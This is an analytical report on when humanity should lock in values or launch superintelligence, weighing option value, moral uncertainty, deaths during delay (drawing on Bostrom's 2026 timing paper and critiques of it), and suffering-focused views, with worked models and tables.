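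They then apply the method to a foundation head with $10 million to give away. Spending it on malaria prevention would buy 100,000 years of healthy human life. Spending it on campaigns against battery cages would improve the lives of 380 million hens. She is 99 percent sure that this improvement has no moral value, and gives a 1 percent chance that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen. In that case the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million human years. Their expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so she should fund malaria prevention.

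If she could find out for certain whether the hens matter, she would switch in the one case in a hundred where they do, and her money would do 137,000 years' worth of good on average. So she should be willing to spend up to 27 percent of a fixed budget to find out. That share is 1 − 100,000/137,000, which has the same form as the largest acceptable loss in the two-option case, except that the loss there is a share of the future's value rather than of a budget.

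The value of moral information falls quickly as the source becomes less reliable. Suppose she asks what most moral philosophers think. If they are right 90 percent of the time, their opinion is worth about 19 percent of her budget. At 75 percent it is worth 2.9 percent, and at about 73 percent or below it is worth nothing. At 70 percent, for example, even if the philosophers sided with the hens, her confidence that hens matter would rise only to 2.3 percent, and malaria would still be the better choice. In the two-option case, any improvement on even odds had some value, but for someone who starts out leaning strongly one way, a slightly better judgment may be worth nothing because it wouldn't change what she does.

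Confidence has a similar effect. If the head of the foundation gave the hens one chance in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, even perfect information would be worth only about 3.6 percent of her budget. If she gave them no chance, she should pay nothing for it. People who are certain of their values will therefore see any period of reflection as pure loss and press for the earliest lock-in, whether or not they are right. But someone who thinks they are probably mistaken can still put a high value on making them wait.

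MacAskill and colleagues apply the method to a choice of career as well. Sophie can become a lawyer and help her family, or work for a charity abroad and save a hundred lives. She is 95 percent sure that helping her family matters a hundred times more than giving strangers the same help. If studying ethics could settle the question, she should be willing to spend a little over 16 of her 40 working years on it. They add that she should spend that long only if she has to, since a few years of study might teach her most of what she needs. Study also takes years from the end of a career, when people often achieve the most. Anyone who compares a civilization's reflection with Sophie's should also check which resources a delay would lose, because they may be worth more or less than those of an average stretch of the future.

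### Whether reflection reduces moral error

MacAskill and colleagues suggest using experience to estimate how reliable moral reflection is. People who have already spent time on ethics can count how often they changed their minds and how much the changes mattered, and others can use the record of people who have. MacAskill and colleagues say that many people came to believe, after studying the arguments, that giving away much of their money is a duty and not merely admirable. They also believe that a far higher proportion of philosophers than of the general public think it wrong to eat meat from factory farms.

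The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that such changes may show only that people are overconfident and swing too far whenever they meet a new argument. MacAskill and colleagues agree that this happens, but reply that overconfidence can also make people keep a view they should have dropped, and that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo make people slower to change their views than they should be. They add that people who study ethics see every argument they would have seen anyway, plus others.

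These replies make it likely that reflection changes minds, but they are weaker evidence that it brings people closer to the truth. If someone has held three incompatible views in turn, at least two of them were wrong, and the current one may be too. The agreement among philosophers might come from the arguments, or from who takes up philosophy and how they are taught.

Evidence from whole societies is also hard to interpret. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, considers two reasons to hope that people will come to agree on what is best, and finds neither convincing. The first is that people with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and that much of their apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. The second is past moral progress. One reason to doubt the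 first is that health and wealth help with almost any aim, so people could agree on them and still want opposite things from the distant future.

Past changes in values may also have been drift rather than progress. People get their moral views from evolved intuitions, upbringing and a tradition of argument, and the first two depend heavily on historical accident. People at the end of any long change tend to see it as progress because they judge the old values by the new ones. A better test of progress is whether the arguments behind the change would have persuaded people who held the old view. This test is still imperfect, since people can be persuaded of falsehoods.

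A simple model shows how drift limits what waiting can achieve. Suppose that each year a society with the wrong values has a 4 percent chance of correcting them, and one with the right values has a 1 percent chance of losing them. A society's chance of being right then tends towards 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, however long it waits. Starting from even odds, it takes about 14 years to get halfway, to 65 percent. If it starts with a 90 percent chance of being right, that chance falls towards 80 percent. If gaining and losing the right values are equally likely, a society that starts at even odds stays there, so it bears the losses from delay without improving its chances.

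The case for waiting depends on whether people correct moral errors faster than they acquire new ones, which probably depends on how they spend the time. Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives through the passage of time or through separate research, whatever the planner does. But people may learn about values partly by trying out new institutions and ways of life, and a pause that restricts such experiments would then slow the learning that is supposed to justify it.

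### When successors would not use the option

For moral information to be useful to a society, enough people with power must also be willing to act on it. MacAskill and colleagues mention a version of the ice-cream seller who knows he is too lazy to rent a stall even when he ought to, so even an accurate forecast is useless to him. *Convergence and Compromise* describes the opposite kind of person, Alice, who wants to do whatever is best and would change course if she learned that something else was better.

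The EA Forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* criticizes one argument for preventing extinction even if we are unsure whether humanity's future will be good. The argument is that later generations can always decide to end civilization, but nobody can bring it back. The post argues that a terrible world is unlikely to have rulers who would reflect carefully and agree to end civilization, because a world with such rulers would probably not be so terrible.

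The post collects several versions of the objection. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious control, where those in charge would make worse decisions than people would today. Lukas Gloor, who writes about suffering-focused views, says that relying on option value makes people act on such views only if wise and open-minded altruists control the future. He says action is least needed in that case, because the altruists will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if people settle distant stars before they have reflected together, they may be too far apart to coordinate on anything.

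In the two-option case, the objection applies to *q*, because its value depends on whoever chooses after the wait using what people have learned. Suppose that careful successors would choose rightly 90 percent of the time and careless ones 30 percent of the time. If waiting loses no value, it beats an even chance of choosing rightly today only when successors are more than one-third likely to be careful. That threshold rises to 43 percent if waiting loses 10 percent of the value, and to 89 percent if it loses 40 percent.

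The post is about extinction, and one commenter asked for a new title because readers might take the current one to mean that keeping options open never works. The risk that later decision makers will be careless favors an early lock-in only if they are likely to be worse than present ones, who may be careless too. Nor does that risk justify seizing the decision, since people who are sure that nobody after them can be trusted are likely to be overconfident about their own values.

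Gloor thinks option value still matters. Some risk of bad outcomes would remain even after a long reflection, and later people could reduce it. They would also know more, perhaps about how to reason about infinite amounts of value, and this might change what people should fear. If many people come to hold a view on reflection, the future may be better by that view's standards than it seems now. He thinks these considerations make preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so.

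Another commenter strengthens the objection. Even after careful reflection, humanity might accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous happiness, or endorse harsh retribution. Keeping options open works best when your future self will do the choosing, but humanity as a whole may choose something you would reject. The commenter would take no comfort in machines that paused to reflect on the color of paperclips before filling the universe with them. The value of waiting therefore depends partly on how much a person trusts other people's considered judgment. Someone with unusual values should expect less from a long reflection than someone whose values most people share.

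The weakness could also be a reason to work on the reflection, so that careful people are more likely to be in charge when the choice comes. Jordan Arel's *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* (2025) defines "optimal reflection" as the process with the highest expected value for weighing every crucial consideration and planning humanity's future. Candidates include the long reflection and coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Arel doesn't expect anyone to set up such a process in one step. He would start with research on how to design it, then create conditions that reliably lead to deeper reflection.

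Arel uses a preliminary mathematical model to compare this work with work to prevent extinction. His break-even figures fit an expected value of *S*(1 + 9*R*), where *S* is the chance that humanity survives, *R* is the chance that it then reflects well, and good reflection is assumed to make the future ten times as valuable. With *S* at 44 percent and *R* at 33 percent, an extra percentage point on either is worth almost exactly the same. Even if good reflection made the future infinitely better, an extra point of *R* would be worth only a third more than an extra point of *S*, because people have to survive in order to reflect.

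Arel nevertheless suggests that work on reflection could plausibly be five times as valuable as AI safety work at present, mainly because he estimates that at most a hundred people work on reflection, compared with about 1,200 in AI safety. In this comparison, he assumes the tenfold gain from reflection. He published the essay as a draft for reviewers and says he does not yet endorse its conclusions.

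He also holds that people would have to lock in the process of reflection itself, or later events would probably undo it. They would fix a procedure instead of particular values, but they would still have to decide whose judgment counts, and by what rules, before they could learn from the reflection whether they had chosen well.

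## People who die during the wait

On a person-affecting view, the main cost of waiting is that people die who would otherwise have enjoyed the good outcome. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) explains why this is a reason against caution. Most of the paper is about standard utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible no matter whose it is, and concludes that they should put safety ahead of speed. Section IV discusses person-affecting utilitarians, whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. For them, human extinction is bad only because it makes those people's lives worse, not because it prevents further lives.

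What such a utilitarian should do depends on whether anyone now alive could live long enough to share in the settlement of space. If nobody could, extinction would shorten the lives of the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote by about 40 years on average. He calls that a large disaster, but one on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would therefore be very important, but would not outweigh everything else.

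He then argues that nobody should be so sure. Forecasts of technology have a poor record, so he sees at least a 1 percent chance of breakthroughs that would let some people now alive survive that long. Those people might gain billions of subjective years and far greater mental powers. Extra money soon loses its value to an individual (he remarks that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means), but it is far from clear that extra health and mental capacity lose value as sharply. If they don't, even a small chance of such a life is worth an enormous amount to people now alive.

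People alive today can benefit from a flourishing future only if humanity survives and they live long enough to see it. When speed and safety conflict, a standard utilitarian should always choose safety. A person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) does not work out where the balance lies, but Bostrom does in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

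### Forty years or 1,400

The 2026 paper begins with a choice between launching a superintelligent AI system today and never launching one. It uses the same lifespans as Bostrom's timing formula: 1,400 more years on average after a successful launch and 40 without one, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

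(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. At that level of risk, people keep only a 3 percent chance of a successful launch, but 3 percent of 1,400 years is still about 40 years.

Bostrom rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a player who declines to play is safe, while 170,000 people will go on dying every day if nobody builds superintelligence. He compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation and will die without it.

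The 97 percent figure depends on how much superintelligence would lengthen and improve lives. If it left ageing untreated and raised average remaining life expectancy by only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would rise to 67 percent.

### Discounting, quality and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds assumptions that many people would consider more realistic. The table shows their combined effect, with each row keeping the assumptions of the rows above. The last two columns assume an initial risk of 50 percent that falls 10 percent a year. All the figures are this report's own calculations from his formulas.

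| Assumption added | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: every year of life counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Pure time preference of 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years have diminishing value (γ = 0.26) | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting has the largest effect on the first column because it reduces the value of the added years of life. At 3 percent a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. A modest time preference cuts the acceptable risk by more than half. It also lengthens the best wait here, but would shorten the wait if life after the launch were much better than life now.

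A better life after the launch raises the acceptable risk and shortens the best wait, but only up to a point. If that life were ten times as good instead of twice, and extra years kept their full value, the best wait would be 4.1 years. If it were infinitely good, the best wait would still be 3.6 years, because people would care almost entirely about reaching the good outcome, and a short delay that makes the launch safer improves their chances.

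The parameter γ measures how quickly extra life loses value. Bostrom assigns a life of *x* quality-adjusted, discounted years a utility of *x*^(1−γ)/(1−γ). If γ is 0, a tenth century is worth as much as the first. He takes 0.26 as a typical estimate from health economics, with 0.15 and 0.35 as low and high values. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would also refuse, but would accept once the chance of survival reached 60 percent. Most people would probably want far better odds. The estimates also come from studies of ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence of how people would value their ninth century.

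Another simplification in the model, a death rate of one in 40 a year from the start, shortens the waits considerably. It gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. The real rate is currently a little under 0.8 percent a year, based on 170,000 deaths a day among roughly eight billion people. At that rate, the best wait in the first row would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. The true answer is somewhat below 20, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The earlier sections also used 2.5 percent for ordinary mortality, so their waits are too short for the same reason. The 97 percent figure isn't affected, since it depends only on life expectancy.

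### Old and young, rich and poor

Individuals can differ greatly from the average. Under Bostrom's basic formula, again with even odds and risk falling 10 percent a year, someone with ten years to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. People who are poor, ill or miserable also have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

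Deaths during the wait matter most to prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Since badly off people tend to gain from an earlier launch, Bostrom concludes that a prioritarian should usually want to launch sooner than someone who weighs everyone equally. He finds that people in poorer countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poorer countries have younger populations.

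How far the conclusion holds depends on what makes a person's lifespan a misfortune:

- If those with the fewest years left are worst off, old people get extra weight, and the wait shortens.
- If those who have lived the fewest years are worst off, children get extra weight, and the wait lengthens. Bostrom rejects this measure. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim.
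- If those with the shortest total lives are worst off, the wait probably shortens in rich countries, where people around 80 can expect the shortest total lives and the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. High infant mortality makes the result unclear in poor countries.

On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. This view supports a longer wait because it removes most of the value of a 1,400-year life, although the better quality of the remaining years still counts. The young also have the most to lose, since a failed launch could deprive them of decades that the old have already had, and the view gives their interests more weight for the same reason. Suppose a 20-year-old can expect to live 45 of the 50 years left before she turns 70, and a successful launch would guarantee all 50. She should accept a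 risk of no more than 10 percent to launch now rather than never. If a successful launch also made those years twice as good, she should accept up to 55 percent.

Bostrom thinks people who hold this view mistake the hardships of old age for a limit on the value of life. Illness, loneliness and failing abilities make extra years less attractive today, but successful medicine would remove them. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Relatives and others who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to lose time. This is good evidence that extra years still have value after 70. It is weaker evidence about life at 700, and a person could accept it while still thinking that extra years eventually stop adding value.

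### When the prize is wealth

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks a similar question about prosperity, namely when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton seminar series, summarizes the model in its notes on a talk he gave. A planner chooses how many years to use AI. More years bring more growth in consumption but also a higher chance of human extinction, and the planner maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption. The planner should stop when another year would raise utility by a smaller proportion than it would lower the chance of survival. This is Binder's condition with economic growth in place of safety progress.

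How long the planner should use AI depends heavily on how much people gain from being richer. Suppose AI makes everyone 10 percent richer each year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times what a person spends in it. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should use AI for 40 years. People would then be about 55 times richer, and humanity would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

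On the second assumption, even unlimited wealth is worth a one-off risk of no more than about 14 percent, because it can raise well-being by only a sixth. If AI also doubled the length of life, the acceptable risk would rise to 57 percent. These numbers are illustrations, but Bostrom reports that Jones's results show the same pattern. They are very sensitive to diminishing utility, and people can tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. The person-affecting case for speed therefore depends mostly on longer lives, and a society that expected only wealth from an early choice would have much less reason to hurry.

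Houlden extended Jones's model to include growth that does not come from AI, as well as safety progress during a pause. Houlden's post on the extension, ‘The AI Dilemma’, added a correction in August 2025. The original code had found local peaks instead of the best overall pause length, and the new code recommends a pause in some cases where the original had not. The stopping rule can also stop at a local peak when learning speeds up.

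### Does the argument justify killing most people?

The 97 percent figure drew the sharpest criticism. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so one reader imagined a policy that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. The simple model scores this policy the same as a launch with a 97 percent risk of killing everyone, yet almost everyone would find the policy abhorrent. The launch looks worse than the policy to anyone who cares even a little about later generations, because the policy leaves survivors who could rebuild.

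Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. The model leaves out diminishing value and fairness, which he considers later in the paper. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery also produces extreme inequality, which some egalitarians object to even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

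The critic answered that the problem remains in the more elaborate models at lower levels of risk. If a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic formula is after 8.8 years, when there is still a 32 percent chance that everyone dies. Average life expectancy is then 774 years. Waiting 40 years would cut the risk to about 6 percent, but average life expectancy would fall to about 507 years, because most people now alive would die before the launch.

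The reply about killing and letting die protects the argument against the comparison with a massacre, but it also weakens the case for speed. If causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, then deaths from a reckless launch should count for more than deaths from disease during a delay. The stopping rule would then need a lower threshold, as it does whenever a bad outcome is worse than nothing. A defender of faster AI development objected that a cancer patient who dies because somebody blocked a cure has been harmed, whatever people call it. Another commenter replied that harming people differs from failing to help them, and that nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure. The defender answered that retiring differs from stopping others by force, and compared a government that halts research to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. That comparison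 assumes that the operation endangers only the patient, whereas a government that halts a dangerous launch also protects everyone a failure would kill.

### What people want besides a long life

Other critics accepted that existing people matter most but argued that these people care about more than years of good life. They also want their children to live happily and the world not to end. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out, since old people might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren and young people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. If the old get prioritarian weight, so do the grandchildren they love, which shifts the balance slightly towards a longer wait. He agreed that a wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis, which his paper does not provide.

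Even a modest wish to help future generations can make the best wait much longer. One reader adapted Bostrom's basic model so that people would sacrifice 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the case above, with a 50 percent risk that falls 5 percent a year, they would wait almost 22 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch would be 16 percent instead of 32. Life expectancy falls slowly just after the wait that maximizes it, so giving up a little life expectancy allows a much safer launch.

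It is uncertain how strongly people hold such wishes. A defender of Bostrom's approach pointed out that birth rates are falling, that politics is mostly about the living, and that a survey by Schubert and colleagues found that people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. A critic replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily to the end. Bostrom thought that "benefit current citizens" describes governments' behavior better than equal concern for all possible people, though he did not claim that they follow any one moral theory. Both sides may be right, since people could care far less about distant generations than about their own families and still care enough to give up a tenth of their life expectancy.

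Häggström raises the same problem by looking at people's actual preferences. He expects an average person to refuse a thousand years of life even at a 1 percent risk. Diminishing value alone can't explain this refusal. A person with 40 years left would need a γ of about 0.997 to turn down 1,000 years at a 1 percent risk of immediate death, and at that γ the extra 960 years would add only about 1 percent to the value of her life. She more likely cares about everyone else who would die, distrusts the promise, or doesn't want to live that long. Some people may be confused about what they want, as Häggström allows a defender might say, but he regards overriding them on this scale as unacceptable paternalism.

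### Whether a view about existing people deserves this much attention

Some readers objected to the whole exercise. One argued that the same reasoning would have told any earlier generation to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality, which would probably have ended in extinction long ago. In the simple model, just over a 3 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life would have been enough to justify the gamble. The objection is strong against a society that follows only the person-affecting view, but weaker against someone who also gives weight to other views, because concern for later generations would have ruled out such gambles.

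Bostrom defends himself by saying that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be one component of a more complex view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" in which competing moral theories bargain. He worked out the impersonal view in earlier papers and considers that view even further from how governments decide. He sees value in following each position to its conclusions.

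Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should build superintelligence soon, and the modest one is that this follows if only existing people matter. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish the person-affecting analysis first, since a catastrophe might come before he gets to the other one. Although the paper includes a disclaimer about policy, some of its sentences are unconditional, such as the one calling surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence.

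Others thought the paper overdue. One commenter argued that if 10²³ or more potential people count fully, the billions now alive hardly matter by comparison, and he called any moral theory with this result ghastly. Another pointed out that person-affecting views are not selfish. Many people who devote their lives to helping others hold them, because it isn't obvious that creating new happy people is a kindness when existing people are suffering. These are good reasons to take person-affecting views seriously, but they don't show that only existing people count.

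### People who are not yet born

Bostrom's 2003 definition includes people who will come to exist, while the 2026 models count only those already alive. In a footnote to the 2003 paper, he explains why he thinks the difference matters little in practice. Any action that greatly affects the future also changes which sperm fertilize which eggs. Early and late choices would therefore lead to different children being born, and neither would make any particular child better or worse off. He makes an exception for fetuses and fertilized eggs, which already exist and may become people.

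Many people would find this too strict. A government can plan pensions for 2080 without knowing who will claim them. On a looser version of the view, whoever is born counts, and people compare how well each generation does. People who never exist still lose nothing on this version, so extinction takes nothing from later generations. But after a bad lock-in, people go on being born and have to live under the wrong values, so later generations can have a large stake in lock-in even though they have none in extinction.

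Counting people not yet born lengthens the best wait. Suppose one person in 40 dies each year, an equal number are born, and everyone who counts has the same amount at stake. The same number of people still die during each year of delay, but they are a smaller share of everyone who counts. Including everyone born in the next century makes that group 3.5 times as large, so the yearly loss starts at 0.7 percent instead of 2.5 percent. The table gives the best waits when the chance of error starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

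| Births that count | People who count, as a multiple of those now alive | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 years |
| The next 100 years | 3.5 | 18 years |
| The next 1,000 years | 26 | 38 years |
| The next 10,000 years | 251 | 60 years |

Someone who includes 10,000 years of births should therefore accept a wait that most people now alive would not survive. The view still differs from an impersonal one because it gives no reason to increase the population.

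### From superintelligence to lock-in

In Bostrom's model, a single event either ends ageing or kills everyone, but a value lock-in might do neither. For example, a treaty that permanently divided the galaxy among today's great powers could be a terrible mistake without shortening any living person's life, and a wise treaty might not cure anyone. Applying his results to lock-in therefore also requires estimating how well living people would do after a bad choice and how much an early choice would help them survive.

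Let *b* be the value of a bad lock-in to people now alive, as a share of the value of a good one. If a bad choice kills them, *b* is 0, as in the stopping rule. If they get the same medical treatments but live under poor institutions, *b* might be 0.5 or more. The threshold becomes

*p** = *c*/[(*c* + *r*)(1 − *b*)]

Suppose the chance of error starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and the waiting cost is 2.5 percent. Raising *b* from 0 to 0.5 then doubles the acceptable error from 19 to 38 percent and shortens the wait from nine years to two and a half. If *b* is above about 0.62, people now alive have no reason to wait. Bostrom similarly says that the tolerable chance of building a misaligned superintelligence might be as high as 100 percent, since such a system would not necessarily kill everyone.

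But *b* can also be negative. One reader objected that Bostrom ignores outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under a few people who control the machines. Long lives would make this worse because the victims would suffer for centuries. A negative *b* therefore lengthens the wait.

The waiting cost also depends on the probability that choosing now would bring the treatments sooner, because it includes only the deaths that an earlier choice would have prevented. That probability might be low because medicine will advance at its own pace whatever is chosen, or because the new order would reserve the treatments for a few. If it is 10 percent, the waiting cost falls from 2.5 percent to about 0.25 percent a year.

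| Value of a bad lock-in to people now alive | Best wait if an early choice would save them | Best wait if there is a 10% chance that it would |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as a good one | 2.5 years | 23 years |
| Worth nothing (everyone dies) | 9 years | 29 years |
| As bad as a good one is good | 16 years | 36 years |

These waits again start from even odds, with error falling 10 percent a year. The chance that an early choice saves lives matters more here than the harm of a bad choice, and has been studied less. That chance is high for deploying a superintelligent system whose values nobody can change afterwards, because the system would bring the medicine and lock in the values at the same time. Bostrom's results apply almost directly in that case. The chance is low for a constitution or a plan for settling space. If it is zero, deaths from ageing and disease give no reason to hurry,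 and any improvement in the choice that living people would notice is worth waiting for.

If a lock-in would neither save people now alive nor change their lives much, its date matters very little to them, even if the choice governs the next billion years. A person-affecting view that counts only the living is then close to indifferent about when to choose, and people who hold it can accept a long delay for the sake of later generations while giving up almost nothing by their own standards.

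## Suffering that continues during the wait

Once everyone now alive has died, their deaths add nothing more to the harm of delay, but suffering can continue for as long as the wait does. On a suffering-focused view, the harm from a year of delay is at most all the suffering in that year.

### What a year of delay can prolong

The best-measured part is serious health-related suffering, which Scimex's *Global demand for palliative care has risen by 74%* defines as pain and lost quality of life that nobody can relieve without professional help. Knaul, Arreola-Ornelas and colleagues estimated in *The evolution of serious health-related suffering from 1990 to 2021* that almost 73.5 million people experienced it in 2021, 74 percent more than in 1990. Population growth explains only half of the rise. *Global Assessment of Palliative Care Need* (2025) reports an earlier estimate that some 61 million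 people spent at least 6 billion days in serious suffering in 2015. That is about 98 days each, or 16 million years in total.

Poverty affects far more people, usually less intensely. According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, 811 million people live on less than $3 a day in 2026, down from 2.3 billion in 1990. The United Nations' *No poverty* puts the number at 826 million. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) explains that people below this line typically can't meet basic needs such as food and shelter. The decline has stalled, and Mahler reports a projection in which 600 million more people could fall into extreme poverty by 2050.

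Farmed animals outnumber both groups. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* reports 83 billion deaths in 2022, excluding male chicks killed by the egg industry. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* puts the 2023 total above 85.4 billion, up 1.79 percent in one year. The number of animals alive at any time is a better measure of suffering than the number of deaths, since a chicken raised for meat lives for only a few weeks. Green Queen, a food news site, reports an estimate of 23 billion land animals on factory farms. Fish would add many more. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day* puts their deaths at hundreds of millions a day, but most records give the weight of the catch rather than the number of fish.

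Adding these figures together requires deciding how much an animal's suffering counts. If a year on a factory farm counted as a hundredth of a year of serious human pain, the animals would add the equivalent of 230 million human years of such pain annually, about 14 times the human total for serious health-related suffering. The two totals would be equal if the weight were about 1/1,400.

Wild animals' suffering could outweigh all of these, or count for little. Gloor notes in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* that most wild animals die before they can reproduce. In a stable population, each pair leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed, even if it produced thousands. Some people infer that wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness. Others reply that many of the young die as eggs or larvae, perhaps before they can feel anything, that a short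 life may contain only a short period of pain, and that people are poor judges of what a fish enjoys. Whether suffering exceeds happiness matters only to those who think happiness can make up for suffering. On the strictest suffering-focused views, severe pain counts in full however pleasant the rest of the animal's life is.

### A break-even test

Suppose a good lock-in would end present suffering, while a bad one would contain a great deal of suffering. Waiting pays if

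Δ*p* · *L* > *T* · *S*

Here Δ*p* is the fall in the chance of a bad lock-in, *L* is the suffering that lock-in would contain, *T* is the length of the wait in years, and *S* is the suffering that now occurs each year. A ten-year wait that lowers the chance by one percentage point breaks even if the bad lock-in would contain 1,000 years of suffering at the present rate, since 1 percent of 1,000 years is ten years. Both sides use present suffering as the unit, so people needn't agree on how a hen's pain compares with a person's, provided the bad lock-in would contain roughly the same mix of human and animal suffering.

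The test slightly overstates the case against waiting. If a bad lock-in would last until some fixed date, such as the end of life on Earth, an early choice that went wrong would have led to suffering during those ten years anyway. Starting from even odds, and with suffering at its present level, the break-even length is then only about 510 years. Growth in suffering strengthens the case against waiting. If all present suffering grew as fast as slaughter did in 2023, a ten-year wait would contain as much suffering as nearly 11 years at today's level, and a century's wait as much as about 270 years.

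A bad lock-in could last far longer than 1,000 years. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, cites an estimate that Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years. If a lock-in merely continued present suffering for that long, a ten-year wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of this outcome by just over one in a hundred million. In the stopping rule, the waiting cost rate would be one part in a billion a year, for which the earlier table gave best waits of about 170 to 1,500 years.

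These results should make people cautious as well as patient. If such a small fall in the chance justifies waiting, an equally small rise would rule it out, and nobody can estimate the effect of a ten-year delay that precisely. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), Baumann (2020) warns of the fine line between taking expected values seriously and letting tiny chances of enormous stakes decide everything. The test is more convincing when there is a concrete reason to expect the chance to fall by at least a percentage point.

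### Extra weight for present suffering

The break-even test counts suffering equally whenever it occurs. Baumann sets out the case for this impartial view, on which a being's well-being matters equally no matter when it lives. Other people feel that those suffering now have a stronger claim *because* they are suffering now. People on both sides may be equally appalled by the figures above and may give suffering priority over happiness, so the views are easy to confuse, but they can lead to different conclusions about waiting.

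Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends giving extra weight to the present, a view he calls Robust Temporalism. He imagines a woman trapped for life in a bunker with two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years, and she can stop only one. Many people he has asked would stop the first. Lloyd's claim is about duties, so a temporalist can agree that the larger massacre is worse and still think she ought to prevent the smaller one. He compares nearness in time to friendship, which also strengthens duties without making a friend's pain worse than a stranger's. Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, considers a similar ground, partiality towards generations more closely related to us.

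The survey evidence is mixed. Lloyd discusses a 2003 study by Shane Frederick in which 64 percent of respondents called a death from pollution in 100 years and a death next year equally bad. When Frederick asked how many lives a program would have to save in 100 years to match one that saves 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount of about 1.2 percent a year. Lloyd points out that the two answers are compatible if respondents distinguished the badness of a death from the duty to prevent it, but he cautions against drawing firm conclusions from one study.

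With a constant discount of 1.2 percent a year, an endless repetition of present suffering counts for only as much as 85 undiscounted years of it. Lowering the probability of that outcome by one percentage point is worth less than one year of present suffering, but the ten-year wait prolongs that suffering by the equivalent of more than nine. In the stopping rule, the waiting cost rate is now 1.2 percent a year. If the probability falls from 50 to 49 percent over ten years, the learning rate is only 0.2 percent a year, so this temporalist should choose at once.

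Lloyd himself rejects a constant discount because it implies that far-off people eventually count for almost nothing. At 1.2 percent a year, saving one person today would take priority over saving a billion people about 1,800 years from now. He concludes that the weight of distant people must level off above zero, since everyone has some duty to save anyone, however remote. The table shows how much this floor matters for a ten-year wait that lowers the chance of a bad lock-in by one percentage point. It assumes the lock-in would repeat present suffering every year, and the 1 percent floor is only illustrative.

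| Weight of later suffering | How long the bad lock-in must last for the wait to break even |
|---|---|
| Equal to present suffering | 1,000 years |
| Falls 1.2% a year, levelling off at 1% | about 86,000 years |
| Falls 1.2% a year without limit | no length is enough |

A temporalist may refuse waits that an impartial person would accept, but one who takes Lloyd's advice about the floor will usually accept them too if the lock-in would last for millions of years. Even a temporalist with a constant discount may accept a wait, because it also postpones a bad lock-in, which is a benefit to anyone who discounts the future. Starting from even odds, the wait is worthwhile if the bad lock-in would be more than about 1.7 times as bad as the present in every year.

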